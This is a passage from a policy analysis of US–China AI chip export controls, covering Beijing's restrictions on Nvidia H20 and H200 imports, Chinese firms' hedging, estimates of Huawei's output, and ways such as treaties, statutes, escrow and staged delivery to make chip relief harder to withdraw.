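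Reports differ on how firm the guidance was. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. According to Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China told more than a dozen firms to halt purchases. According to a Reuters report in Business World, *China warns tech firms buying Nvidia H20 AI chips* (2025), officials asked Tencent, ByteDance and others why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy some from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the pressure probably worked, although the unsettled 15 percent charge may also have reduced sales.

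The columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in the Taipei Times that Beijing never banned the H20 outright. She also cautioned against reading too much into a widely quoted state-media warning about backdoors, which came from a People's Daily WeChat account. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, judged the warning far from an official rebuke.

### From refusing the H200 to rationing it

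In September 2025 the CAC reportedly ordered companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had said they would order tens of thousands of the chips, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

When Trump announced the H200 decision that December, he said Xi had responded positively. A week later Beijing had neither agreed to the imports nor rejected them in public, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). In January Chinese officials asked some companies to halt their orders while the government decided whether to allow the chips and on what conditions, RTÉ reported, citing the technology publication The Information.

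Accounts of the next few months conflict. Khawam wrote in March that Beijing had granted conditional approvals to major technology companies, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. In June Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that the Chinese government had not yet approved any H200 imports (Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*). Both could be right if officials approved purchases in principle but then withheld the import permits.

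In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A total below 200,000 would be less than a quarter of the number BIS had approved by May. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

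The first deliveries came with a further restriction. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had a US-licensed allowance of up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That probably meant Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there. One person told Reuters that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. MIIT and the NDRC did not answer Reuters' questions.

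### Rules that favour Chinese chips

Beijing's preference for domestic chips partly predates the American reversals of 2025. In 2024 the NDRC introduced energy-efficiency rules for data centres that technically barred new H20 installations. Rhodium Group thought that such rules, even if unenforced, showed Beijing's long-term intention to tilt the market towards Huawei.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. Bresnick describes a wider instruction to data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models) and told chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese manufacturers. The factory quota does not involve Nvidia,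 so neither a wish for better Nvidia chips nor a fear of tracking can explain it.

### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What Beijing would do if it were right |
|---|---|
| Distrust of American supply | Be most cautious where Washington can cut access fastest, and relax if US promises became firmer |
| Protection of Huawei and other Chinese makers | Restrict American chips most where Chinese ones can compete, whatever Washington promises |
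| Bargaining for better chips | Refuse weaker chips until Washington offered a better one, then buy freely |
| Fear of tracking or remote shut-off | Restrict all Nvidia chips, strong or weak, above all in government work, until technical checks satisfied it |

McGuire, the former White House official, favours the bargaining explanation. In an October 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), he said Beijing was probably trying to trade its acceptance of the H20 for access to Blackwell, and had failed. He thought refusing American chips altogether would cripple China's AI industry, because he estimated China's capacity to make seven-nanometre chips at between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth of America's. The timing partly supports him. *For Nvidia* (Chen) points out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, and Trump offered the H200 less than two months after the interview.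 Some US officials saw that chip as a compromise with Nvidia, which had wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell. Beijing's coolness towards the H20 may have contributed to the offer, though Nvidia's lobbying alone could explain it.

McGuire also called Beijing's hesitation over the H200 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Later events fit this less well. By August 2026 Beijing was letting in some H200s, although refusing them had not gotten it any Blackwells. If it had given up on Blackwell, it had no bargaining reason to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong. It may still have been holding out for Blackwell, but then the theory is consistent with both buying and refusing, so the record can do little to test it.

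AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis offered a more specific reading. He told Khawam's readers to expect both motives at once, with China trying to "establish silicon self-sovereignty, while also getting the best possible chip in the meantime". If so, China would buy small numbers of the best chip on offer while setting quotas for Chinese ones, which is close to what happened. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made much the same point to state media in January 2026, saying "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

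Fear of tracking is the only motive a Chinese agency has officially stated. It fits the stronger warnings about government work, and it has better grounds now than in July 2025, because Congress and Nvidia are both moving towards tracking chips abroad. But the CAC does not appear to have published any finding against the H20, and a year later Beijing let companies train their most important models on another Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product, at a list price of over $35 billion. Beijing would be unlikely to want that many if it thought Nvidia could switch them off. The chips may not be delivered, though, since the CAC had stopped the RTX Pro 6000D at the order stage.

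The same orders are hard to reconcile with the protection theory. The RTX Pro 5500 would compete with Chinese chips for inference (running finished models), and Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, a quarter of the 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. The other evidence fits the theory well. Officials asked companies why they weren't buying Chinese chips, steered H200s towards training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserved inference for domestic suppliers. Thorbecke thought Beijing was giving Huawei time to catch up. She cited DeepSeek, which reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's hardware even with Huawei engineers on site, and then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference.

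Bessent offered a version of this theory in August 2025, when he said China's reaction showed it was worried that Nvidia would become the standard there. Thorbecke replied that it already was. American officials had also said openly that they were selling chips to keep China dependent, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips even if the supply was reliable.

Chinese commentators have publicly argued for and against buying the H200, and Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* sets out both cases. Some commentators quoted by ThePrint dismissed the offer as "wishful thinking" and attributed it to Nvidia's unsold stock. Such commentary shows which arguments are acceptable in China, but it is weak evidence of the CAC's or the NDRC's reasoning.

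### Separating distrust from protection

Distrust of Washington and a wish to protect Chinese companies mostly lead Beijing to the same policies, because a government that expects to lose American chips would protect Huawei for that reason. A much firmer promise from Washington would lead Beijing to relax its limits if distrust had caused them, but not if Beijing wanted the market for its own companies.

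Washington has never made a binding promise to relax its AI chip controls, so Beijing's response to one is unknown. BIS called its H200 policy discretionary, and officials can drop it overnight. An advanced AI chip from a country that Washington could not pressure would also help show why Beijing restricts US chips. Beijing would welcome that chip if its only concern were American cut-offs, but would restrict it if it wanted to protect Huawei. No such chip exists, because every advanced chip depends on American technology somewhere in its production. The text of Beijing's guidance to companies might also settle which motive it has, but Beijing has not published it.

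The available evidence is indirect. Washington had already let the 600,000 H200s leave for Hong Kong, so there was little risk left that it would stop the delivery. Nvidia could still withhold repairs or software, but a buyer mainly worried about supply would usually want the chips in hand. Worry about supply is an even weaker explanation for the reported condition that most of ByteDance's and Tencent's chips stay outside the mainland, because American officials can reach chips in Hong Kong more easily than chips on the mainland. The condition makes sense if Beijing wanted to reserve mainland data centres for Chinese suppliers or keep Nvidia hardware off mainland networks.

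Rented computing supports the same conclusion. Bresnick notes that ByteDance and Alibaba trained models on American chips in other countries. This form of access was the most exposed to an American cut-off, as the November 2026 rule showed, yet Beijing seems to have allowed it while restricting chips that would have been installed in China. Beijing may have had no alternative for training, but it did not treat the risk of a cut-off as a reason to end this access.

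These facts are evidence that Beijing is not worried about short-term deliveries. They are weaker evidence about whether it fears long-term dependence on an American supplier, which is the distrust that Bresnick and Rhodium describe. Bresnick traces China's drive for its own chips back more than a decade and thinks a pause in US controls does not change Beijing's expectation that Washington could restore them. Rhodium also finds that if Washington sells better chips whenever Huawei improves, China has a further incentive to support Huawei, because doing so gets it better American chips too.

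The desire to protect Chinese chipmakers therefore seems to best explain what officials did, and that desire comes in large part from long-standing distrust of the United States. A firmer American promise might reduce that distrust over many years, but one agreement is unlikely to do so in time to change what Beijing buys under it.

### What this does to the price of a compute limit

In the earlier model, China accepts a deal when its yearly gain, B − C, covers the expected loss from revocation. A more credible US promise lowers h, the revocation risk. Beijing's own restrictions lower B, the yearly value of relief, because China gains nothing from chips it keeps out. In the earlier invented figures, B was 10 and C, what China loses each year from the limit, was 6. If Beijing let in so few chips that B fell to 5, China would lose 1 a year from the deal even if Washington could never revoke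 the relief. Buying fewer chips would also reduce China's loss from a revocation, but China would still reject the deal because its yearly gain would be negative.

If distrust were the main reason for the restrictions, a credible promise would both lower h and persuade Beijing to admit more chips. If the main reason were to protect Chinese chipmakers, the promise would only lower h. American negotiators therefore should not assume that putting relief into a statute would make it valuable enough for Beijing to accept a ceiling in exchange.

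Beijing was prepared to leave Chinese companies short of H200s for the sake of its own industry, so its restrictions do not mean that it places a low value on all American chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 a chip, including its share of the server, against the $25,000 or so assumed earlier for the chip alone. Smuggling risks and shortages elsewhere account for some of the difference, but Chinese companies plainly wanted more H200s than they could get.

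Beijing also loosened its limits when the shortage hurt training badly enough. It seems to treat American chips as a reserve for years when its own supply falls short, which is useful only if the US will still sell them. A credible US promise to relax controls would therefore be worth more to Beijing than one it doubted, even if China bought few American chips in most years. How much more depends on how often Beijing expects shortages, and it will expect them less often as Huawei grows.

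A ceiling would make imports less attractive over time. China is now so short of computing power that it can use every H200 and every Huawei chip it gets. Once it approached the ceiling, each H200 would take the place of a Chinese chip, and Huawei would have a strong case for keeping Nvidia out. Washington would probably also have to offer something that Chinese chipmakers wanted. Access to chipmaking tools is the obvious candidate, but Rhodium classes the controls on those tools among the ones meant to hold China back permanently, and the MATCH Act would tighten them.

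Chinese import limits would also complicate the terms of a deal. If Washington promised only to permit sales, it could license every chip on time while Beijing let in only a tenth of them, and each side could accuse the other of making the deal worthless. If Washington promised deliveries, it could keep its word only if Chinese customs admitted the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that Beijing keeps leverage by approving imports selectively. Beijing would probably resist giving up that leverage.

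The more H200s China buys, the more Nvidia and the US Treasury stand to lose if a president withdraws relief. By holding purchases down, Beijing has kept those potential losses small and has also left few American interests with much reason to defend the sales. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, much of the stock in Hong Kong still lacked permission to enter the mainland.

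## How Chinese firms hedge against another reversal

Chinese technology companies hedge against policy changes in both Washington and Beijing. They buy chips before a ban, split orders between American and Chinese suppliers, rewrite software to run on both kinds of chip, and rent American chips abroad. These hedges reduce the harm from another reversal, but they also make American chips less valuable to the firms that hedge.

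### Buying before a ban

Buying chips early makes financial sense if a ban is likely enough. Suppose a firm can buy a $25,000 chip now or wait a year. Buying now costs it perhaps $7,500, because the chip loses value before the firm needs it. If Washington bans sales in the meantime and the price in China triples, as the price of H200 servers did in the year to October 2026, waiting costs an extra $50,000. The firm should buy early if it puts the chance of a ban above 15 percent (7,500 ÷ 50,000). The $7,500 is a guess, but that threshold is well below 37 percent, the crude estimate of the yearly risk from the record since 2025.

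The Information reported in early April 2025 that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, compared with one million sold in all of 2024, according to an estimate cited by IEEE ComSoc. Fear of a ban was probably not the only reason for the surge, since DeepSeek's models had become very popular that winter. A week later BIS sent its letter. Nvidia told investors that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the new requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion, so most of the $16 billion had probably not arrived.

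Chinese firms had more success stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that they had bought about 13 million stacks by the time US controls on it took effect in December 2024. Each Huawei Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply at most 1.6 million of those chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

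Huawei also used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, although overall investment in chips dipped. Some later purchases were of machines that Washington has not restricted. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond stacked chips together, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. Fear of new controls could explain this increase, but so could Huawei's plans to stack its processors.

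Stockpiled finished chips last longer than stockpiled parts. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) says DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before controls tightened in 2023.

### Splitting orders and renting abroad

The rule on rented computing has pushed the largest buyers further towards Chinese suppliers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 December, says Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit. ByteDance will spend more on its own designs while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the companies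 would not settle the amounts until they knew how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

Chinese firms were already shifting to domestic chips in 2025. Tencent said in September that it had "fully adapted" its AI systems to Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). In August, Cambricon reported a 4,300 percent rise in revenue, which is only possible from a very small base, while Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China, according to Paoli's *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (2025).

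Renting computing power abroad protected firms from Beijing's import limits but not from US restrictions. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing its overseas computing could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, AsiaOne reports. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

Buying Chinese chips protects firms from another US reversal only to the extent that Chinese factories can replace foreign ones. Huawei's Eric Xu concedes that his company's chips are weaker than Nvidia's but says their supply is assured, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Yet Huawei has depended on foreign memory, and since November TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from other Chinese chip designers.

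### What it costs to run on two kinds of chip

Engineers write AI models for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which turns a model's arithmetic into instructions for the processor. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. A model that works on one kind of chip will not necessarily run fast on the other, so a company that uses both has to tune its models twice. Tuning can make a large difference even on the same hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

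The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* reports that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model for months while it rewrote the model's design to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips. By June 2026 the model was running on Huawei's newest platform, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). DeepSeek also published the finished model in standard formats that work with Nvidia's software, so outside users could choose their hardware, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but in September 2026 it was still training its models on Nvidia hardware, according to Inc. Russia.

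Zhipu (also called Z.AI), a Beijing start-up, went further and trained a model on Chinese chips. Brookings describes its GLM-5 as relying entirely on them and as similar to American models in coding ability. But Zhipu fell behind schedule on its next flagship model after Washington restricted overseas computing, so even this company seems to have needed American chips for its most demanding work.

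Compared with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, Huawei's 950DT is a worse value for training models than for running them. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters most in training. The two chips tie on memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing shortages. If Epoch AI's figure predates that increase, the B300 now leads on memory speed per dollar too.

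### How many chips China will make in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some count chips and others count dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. Huawei's main AI chips each contain two large dies. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a 2025 Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, put the company's 2026 plan at about 1.6 million dies, or roughly 800,000 chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a Chinese report of 1.6 million "units", which may be the same figure mislabeled.

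| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | About 800,000 chips | 1.6 million dies, including some from stock |
| The Deep Dive | About 750,000 chips | Production target for one model, the 950PR |
| TrendForce | 1.6 million units | Capacity, including about 600,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Median estimate for all Ascend chips |

The totals therefore differ by a factor of two. Estimates for 2025 were further apart, with SemiAnalysis's figure about four times the US government's. Beijing presumably knows the real figure, and so has a better idea than Washington of what relaxing the controls is worth.

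The disagreement matters less when Huawei's output is compared with American production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same peak eight-bit speed as H200s. That is less than 4 percent of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, which is close to McGuire's estimate. The upper end of Epoch's range is 6 percent. Bresnick puts Huawei below 1 percent, but he counts only its newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors.

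### What the demand for American chips shows

The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications are a poor guide to what Chinese companies wanted, and so to their confidence in American supply. Nvidia and AMD filed the applications, which included chips for Tesla's operations in Shanghai, Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of two other listed buyers and found them empty.

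At an assumed $25,000 each, 3.4 million chips would cost $85 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, Morgan Stanley expected China's entire AI chip market to reach only about $67 billion by 2030. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that the H200 rule would have allowed perhaps 2 million sales. Licences can last four years, so some applications may have covered several years of buying. Buyers who expect officials to cut their orders also have a reason to request more than they need. Tencent's request for 150,000 chips, worth about $3.8 billion, was close to its later annual budget. Alibaba's request was more than six times as large.

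Even genuine demand for 3.4 million chips would not show that Chinese firms trust American supply to last. A company that expected a ban would order as many chips as possible at once, while one that expected steady supply could order them as needed. Work and purchases that would be wasted if American supply lasted are clearer evidence of distrust. Examples include DeepSeek's months of rewriting and Tencent's plans to buy from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though pressure from Beijing may explain some of this. Together, the orders and hedges suggest that these companies badly want American chips but do not expect to keep getting them.

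### Why a later promise buys less

In the earlier model, which uses invented figures, China gains B a year from relief, loses 6 from the compute limit, and loses L if the relief ends. Hedging lowers both B and L.

| Situation | B | L | Revocation risk China can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms depend on American chips | 10 | 20 | 22% a year |
| Chinese chips improve | 8 | 20 | 11% |
| Chinese chips improve and firms can switch quickly | 8 | 10 | 22% |
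| Chinese chips are nearly good enough | 6 | 10 | None |

The third row shows that hedging need not make China more cautious, because a company that can switch quickly loses less when Washington breaks its word. But hedging usually reduces the limits China would accept in return for relief. If Beijing puts the revocation risk at 15 percent a year, it would accept a limit costing up to 7.3 a year in the first case and about 6.7 in the third. If the reversal that prompted the hedging also raised Beijing's estimate of the risk to 20 percent, the most it would accept falls to 6.2. Washington would then have to settle for a looser ceiling in return for the same chips. If Beijing already put the risk above 22 percent, however, hedging would increase the most it would accept, because the smaller loss from a reversal would outweigh the lost benefit.

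Lifting the restrictions does not undo these changes. Once DeepSeek has rewritten a model for Huawei's chips, it has no reason to discard that work when Nvidia's chips return. Epoch AI also describes how Chinese laboratories could improve CANN, Huawei's chip software, by using the chips intensively and exposing its faults, much as American laboratories have improved Nvidia's CUDA. A three-month ban can start that process, and later relief only slows it. The process is still at an early stage, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

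### Do shortages keep relief valuable?

A defender of the bargain could answer that China is so short of chips that none of this matters yet. Estimates of chip supply support that view for the next year or two. The nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have had about as much computing power as everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. When the hoarded memory runs out, Huawei will depend on memory made in China or smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would reach only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Chinese cloud companies also expect their total AI investment to slow, which they could avoid if local chips were an adequate substitute.

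But a shortage raises both the value of relief and the harm from losing it. If B rose from 10 to 14 and L from 20 to 40, China could still tolerate a revocation risk of only 22 percent. A shortage makes Beijing willing to give up more for chips, but it gives Beijing no more reason to expect the supply to continue.

The shortage may also end while a compute limit is still needed. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The same 880,000 H200s would then add only 5 to 7 percent to its output.

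The H200 will lose its technical advantage sooner. Huawei's 950DT has about half the H200's peak eight-bit speed, and City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the next generation will double performance and be ready in the first quarter of 2027. That chip would roughly match the H200's peak speed, though Huawei's weaker software would still make it slower in use. Washington could keep relaxed controls attractive by offering Blackwell chips, but the bill before Congress would forbid that for at least 18 months.

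## Ways to make relief harder to withdraw

Chinese firms hedge against a reversal at their own expense. An agreement could provide some of that protection, either by making relief harder to withdraw or by reducing China's loss if Washington withdraws it anyway. Under the earlier acceptance rule, China agrees to a deal when its yearly gain covers the expected loss from revocation. Either approach would lower that expected loss and so make a deal easier for China to accept. But Washington must still be able to cut off the chips if China breaks the ceiling.

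### Treaties, statutes and executive agreements

The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, which explains who can end each kind of American commitment. The last row covers a statute ordering BIS to grant licences, which is domestic law and not an agreement with China.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it | Notice required |
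|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment, not legally binding | The president | The president | None |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president | Whatever the text sets |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses, often years in advance | Congress; usually also the president, though scholars disagree about agreements that Congress approved after the negotiations | Whatever the text or the statute sets |
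| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president, by long practice | Whatever the text sets |
| Statute ordering licences | Both houses and the president | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds override | None |

All of these measures would still let Washington respond in some way if China cheated. Under international law, a serious breach by one side can entitle the other to withdraw from an agreement, and a statute could require BIS to stop issuing export licenses after a breach.

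A treaty protects relief less than the two-thirds Senate vote it requires suggests. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, and presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties since. The Senate approved the UN climate convention without opposition in 1992. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it in a memorandum to department heads, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The convention requires a year's notice, but according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the United States had already stopped behaving like a member in 2025, when it skipped key meetings and failed to file a mandatory emissions report.

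Notice periods slow some exits. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its terms did not let him finish until November 2020, and his administration followed that timetable. A notice clause in a chip deal would protect China much less, because BIS could still revoke the licences overnight under American law. That would breach the agreement, but China could not enforce it in an American court.

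Congress could close that gap by statute. It could forbid BIS to refuse or revoke a licence under the deal unless China had broken the ceiling or Washington had given 12 months' notice, and it could let Nvidia sue if BIS disobeyed. The law would also have to amend any ban on Blackwell sales if the deal covered those chips. A later Congress could repeal the law, even against the president's wishes. In 1986, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto of a bill that required him to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa.

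A statute would give the strongest legal protection, but it is also the least likely option because Congress is about to legislate in the opposite direction. It could also be too rigid. If the drafters defined a breach too narrowly, BIS would have to keep licensing chips while Congress debated an amendment.

### How long treaties and executive agreements last

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) found that treaties outlast congressional-executive agreements. An earlier draft describes the data as all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list, between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis to estimate how long agreements last, counting an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. The difference remained after he controlled for subject, partner country, president and other factors. He argues that treaties last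 longer because a president who takes on the political burden of winning over the Senate signals that he is serious.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos objects that Nyarko leaves out how long the parties meant each agreement to last (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on American farm goods. In Nyarko's data, each one that expired would look like a failure, though the trade continued and the two governments were only updating its terms. Among the 76 agreements involving the United States in Koremenos's own random sample of 234, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term.

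Koremenos's criticism weakens the case for a treaty, and so does the way presidents choose when to use one. A president who sends a treaty to the Senate usually expects to get 67 votes, so treaties may last because they already had broad support. Chip relief would not gain that support by becoming a treaty. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration. *Treaties in Force* also records only whether an agreement is legally in force, not whether Washington is honouring it. The climate convention, for example, remained in force throughout 2025.

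Her best example for a compute limit is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room to grow, as they expected to. A fixed term with renegotiation made the deal possible, and by 1983 Brazil's quota had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Huawei is in roughly the position of the African growers. With a 15-year ceiling, China would be agreeing to a number based on guesses about Huawei's output in the 2030s. A four-year ceiling with a scheduled renegotiation would be easier to accept and probably easier to keep. Four years would also give a data centre's owner more time to recover its cost than the suspension of the affiliates rule, which BIS set for one year and then extended by two months.

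### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the July 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from US, EU and UN sanctions. China was one of the six powers that negotiated the deal with Iran, so it was a participant when the United States withdrew.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen" if Congress had not approved it (Senator Cotton's office, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*). Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that revoking it would be "a blatant violation of international law" (Rome 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*).

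Congress then passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which barred the president from easing statutory sanctions for 30 days after he submitted a deal, or 60 days if he submitted it between 10 July and 7 September. Congress could block relief by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. In September 2015 Senate Democrats prevented a vote on one, and the deal went ahead. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the 2015 law's review periods, including the summer dates.

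The law also made it easier to end relief later. Every 90 days the president had to decide whether he could certify that Iran was complying and that suspending sanctions was "vital to the national security interests of the United States". If he did not, the leaders of either party in Congress had 60 days to introduce a bill to restore the sanctions under fast-track rules. Iran could therefore keep every term and still lose the certification, because part of the test concerned American interests. Trump refused to certify in October 2017, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Congress did not restore the sanctions, so he later did it himself.

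Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) explains that the Obama and Trump administrations had both treated the deal, an unsigned document listing "voluntary measures", as a political commitment that a president could abandon. Congress had also let presidents waive the sanctions, so Trump only had to stop waiving them. Zarif's legal argument depended on a UN Security Council resolution that "calls upon" states to support the deal, and lawyers disagree about whether those words are binding. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues that Congress should take part even in leaving political agreements like this one, but Trump did not seek its approval.

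After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it restored sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Iran, giving them 90 to 180 days to wind down. The other five powers stayed in the deal, and an EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Large European firms left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market. Other countries could do even less to guarantee relief from chip controls, since they cannot make advanced chips without American technology.

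For Beijing, the Iran nuclear deal is strong evidence that compliance does not protect relief from a president who opposes it. Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium before most of the relief began in January 2016, and the relief lasted about 28 months. But Republicans had opposed the deal almost unanimously from the start, and Trump had campaigned against it. A chip deal would have better prospects if a president could find supporters for it in both parties. Iran kept to its limits for about a year after the American exit and then exceeded them step by step. Its only effective response was to rebuild what it had given up, and that would be much slower for a country that had postponed building chip factories.

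### Delivering chips early

Early delivery would protect China without a promise from Congress, because BIS cannot take back chips already running in Chinese data centres. Suppose Washington sends enough chips at the start to halve China's loss from a revocation, from 20 to 10 in the invented figures used earlier. China could then tolerate a revocation risk of about 44 percent a year, up from about 22 percent. That is above the crude estimate of 37 percent from Washington's record since January 2025, but below the 50 percent estimate that counts Nvidia's own halt. On the lower estimate, China could accept the deal even if Washington behaved no better than it has.

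A later president could still cut off spare parts and technical help overnight, so sellers should include a stock of spares with the chips.

This protection harms Washington if China cheats, because Washington cannot recall the chips. The chips do lose value as they age. If chips last five years and lose value evenly, one delivered two years before a breach has 60 percent of its value left. An early delivery of 200,000 H200s would provide nearly a quarter as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but under 2 percent of what Huawei might make in 2030 on optimistic assumptions. The harm to Washington would therefore be greatest if China cheated soon after the delivery.

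Escrow is meant to protect both sides by having a neutral custodian hold the chips and release them once inspectors confirmed that China had done its part. Its reliability would depend more on where the chips were stored than on the custodian's neutrality. If they were in Singapore, American export law would still apply, and BIS could forbid their release. There is a precedent in Qatar, which Washington persuaded to freeze Iran's $6 billion even though Iran had kept its side of the deal. If the chips were in China, Beijing could seize them.

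Stored chips also lose value. If they depreciate by a fifth a year, 100,000 H200s at $25,000 each would lose about $42 million a month in the warehouse. This loss puts some pressure on both governments to settle disputes quickly and is a reason to keep the stock small.

### Exchanging in stages

Granting relief in small stages limits what either side can lose at once. If Nvidia delivered chips in 16 quarterly batches, each after a satisfactory inspection, a breach by China or a withdrawal by the US would make the other side lose little more than one batch, or about 6 percent of the total. Washington could respond to cheating by withholding the next batch. The trade truce's matched suspensions work similarly, and both governments have kept them so far.

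Staged relief is weakest at the end. Once the sixteenth batch arrives, China has no further delivery to lose, and because Washington knows this, it may hesitate over the fifteenth. The usual remedy is to avoid an obvious last stage. The governments could negotiate the next four-year term during the third year, so that each always has something to gain from continuing.

Inspections are harder to divide into stages than deliveries. Beijing could open its data centres one region at a time, starting with those that American intelligence probably already knows about. But Washington could not rely on the ceiling until inspectors had seen most of the country, so for the first year or so it would send chips in return for a partial count.

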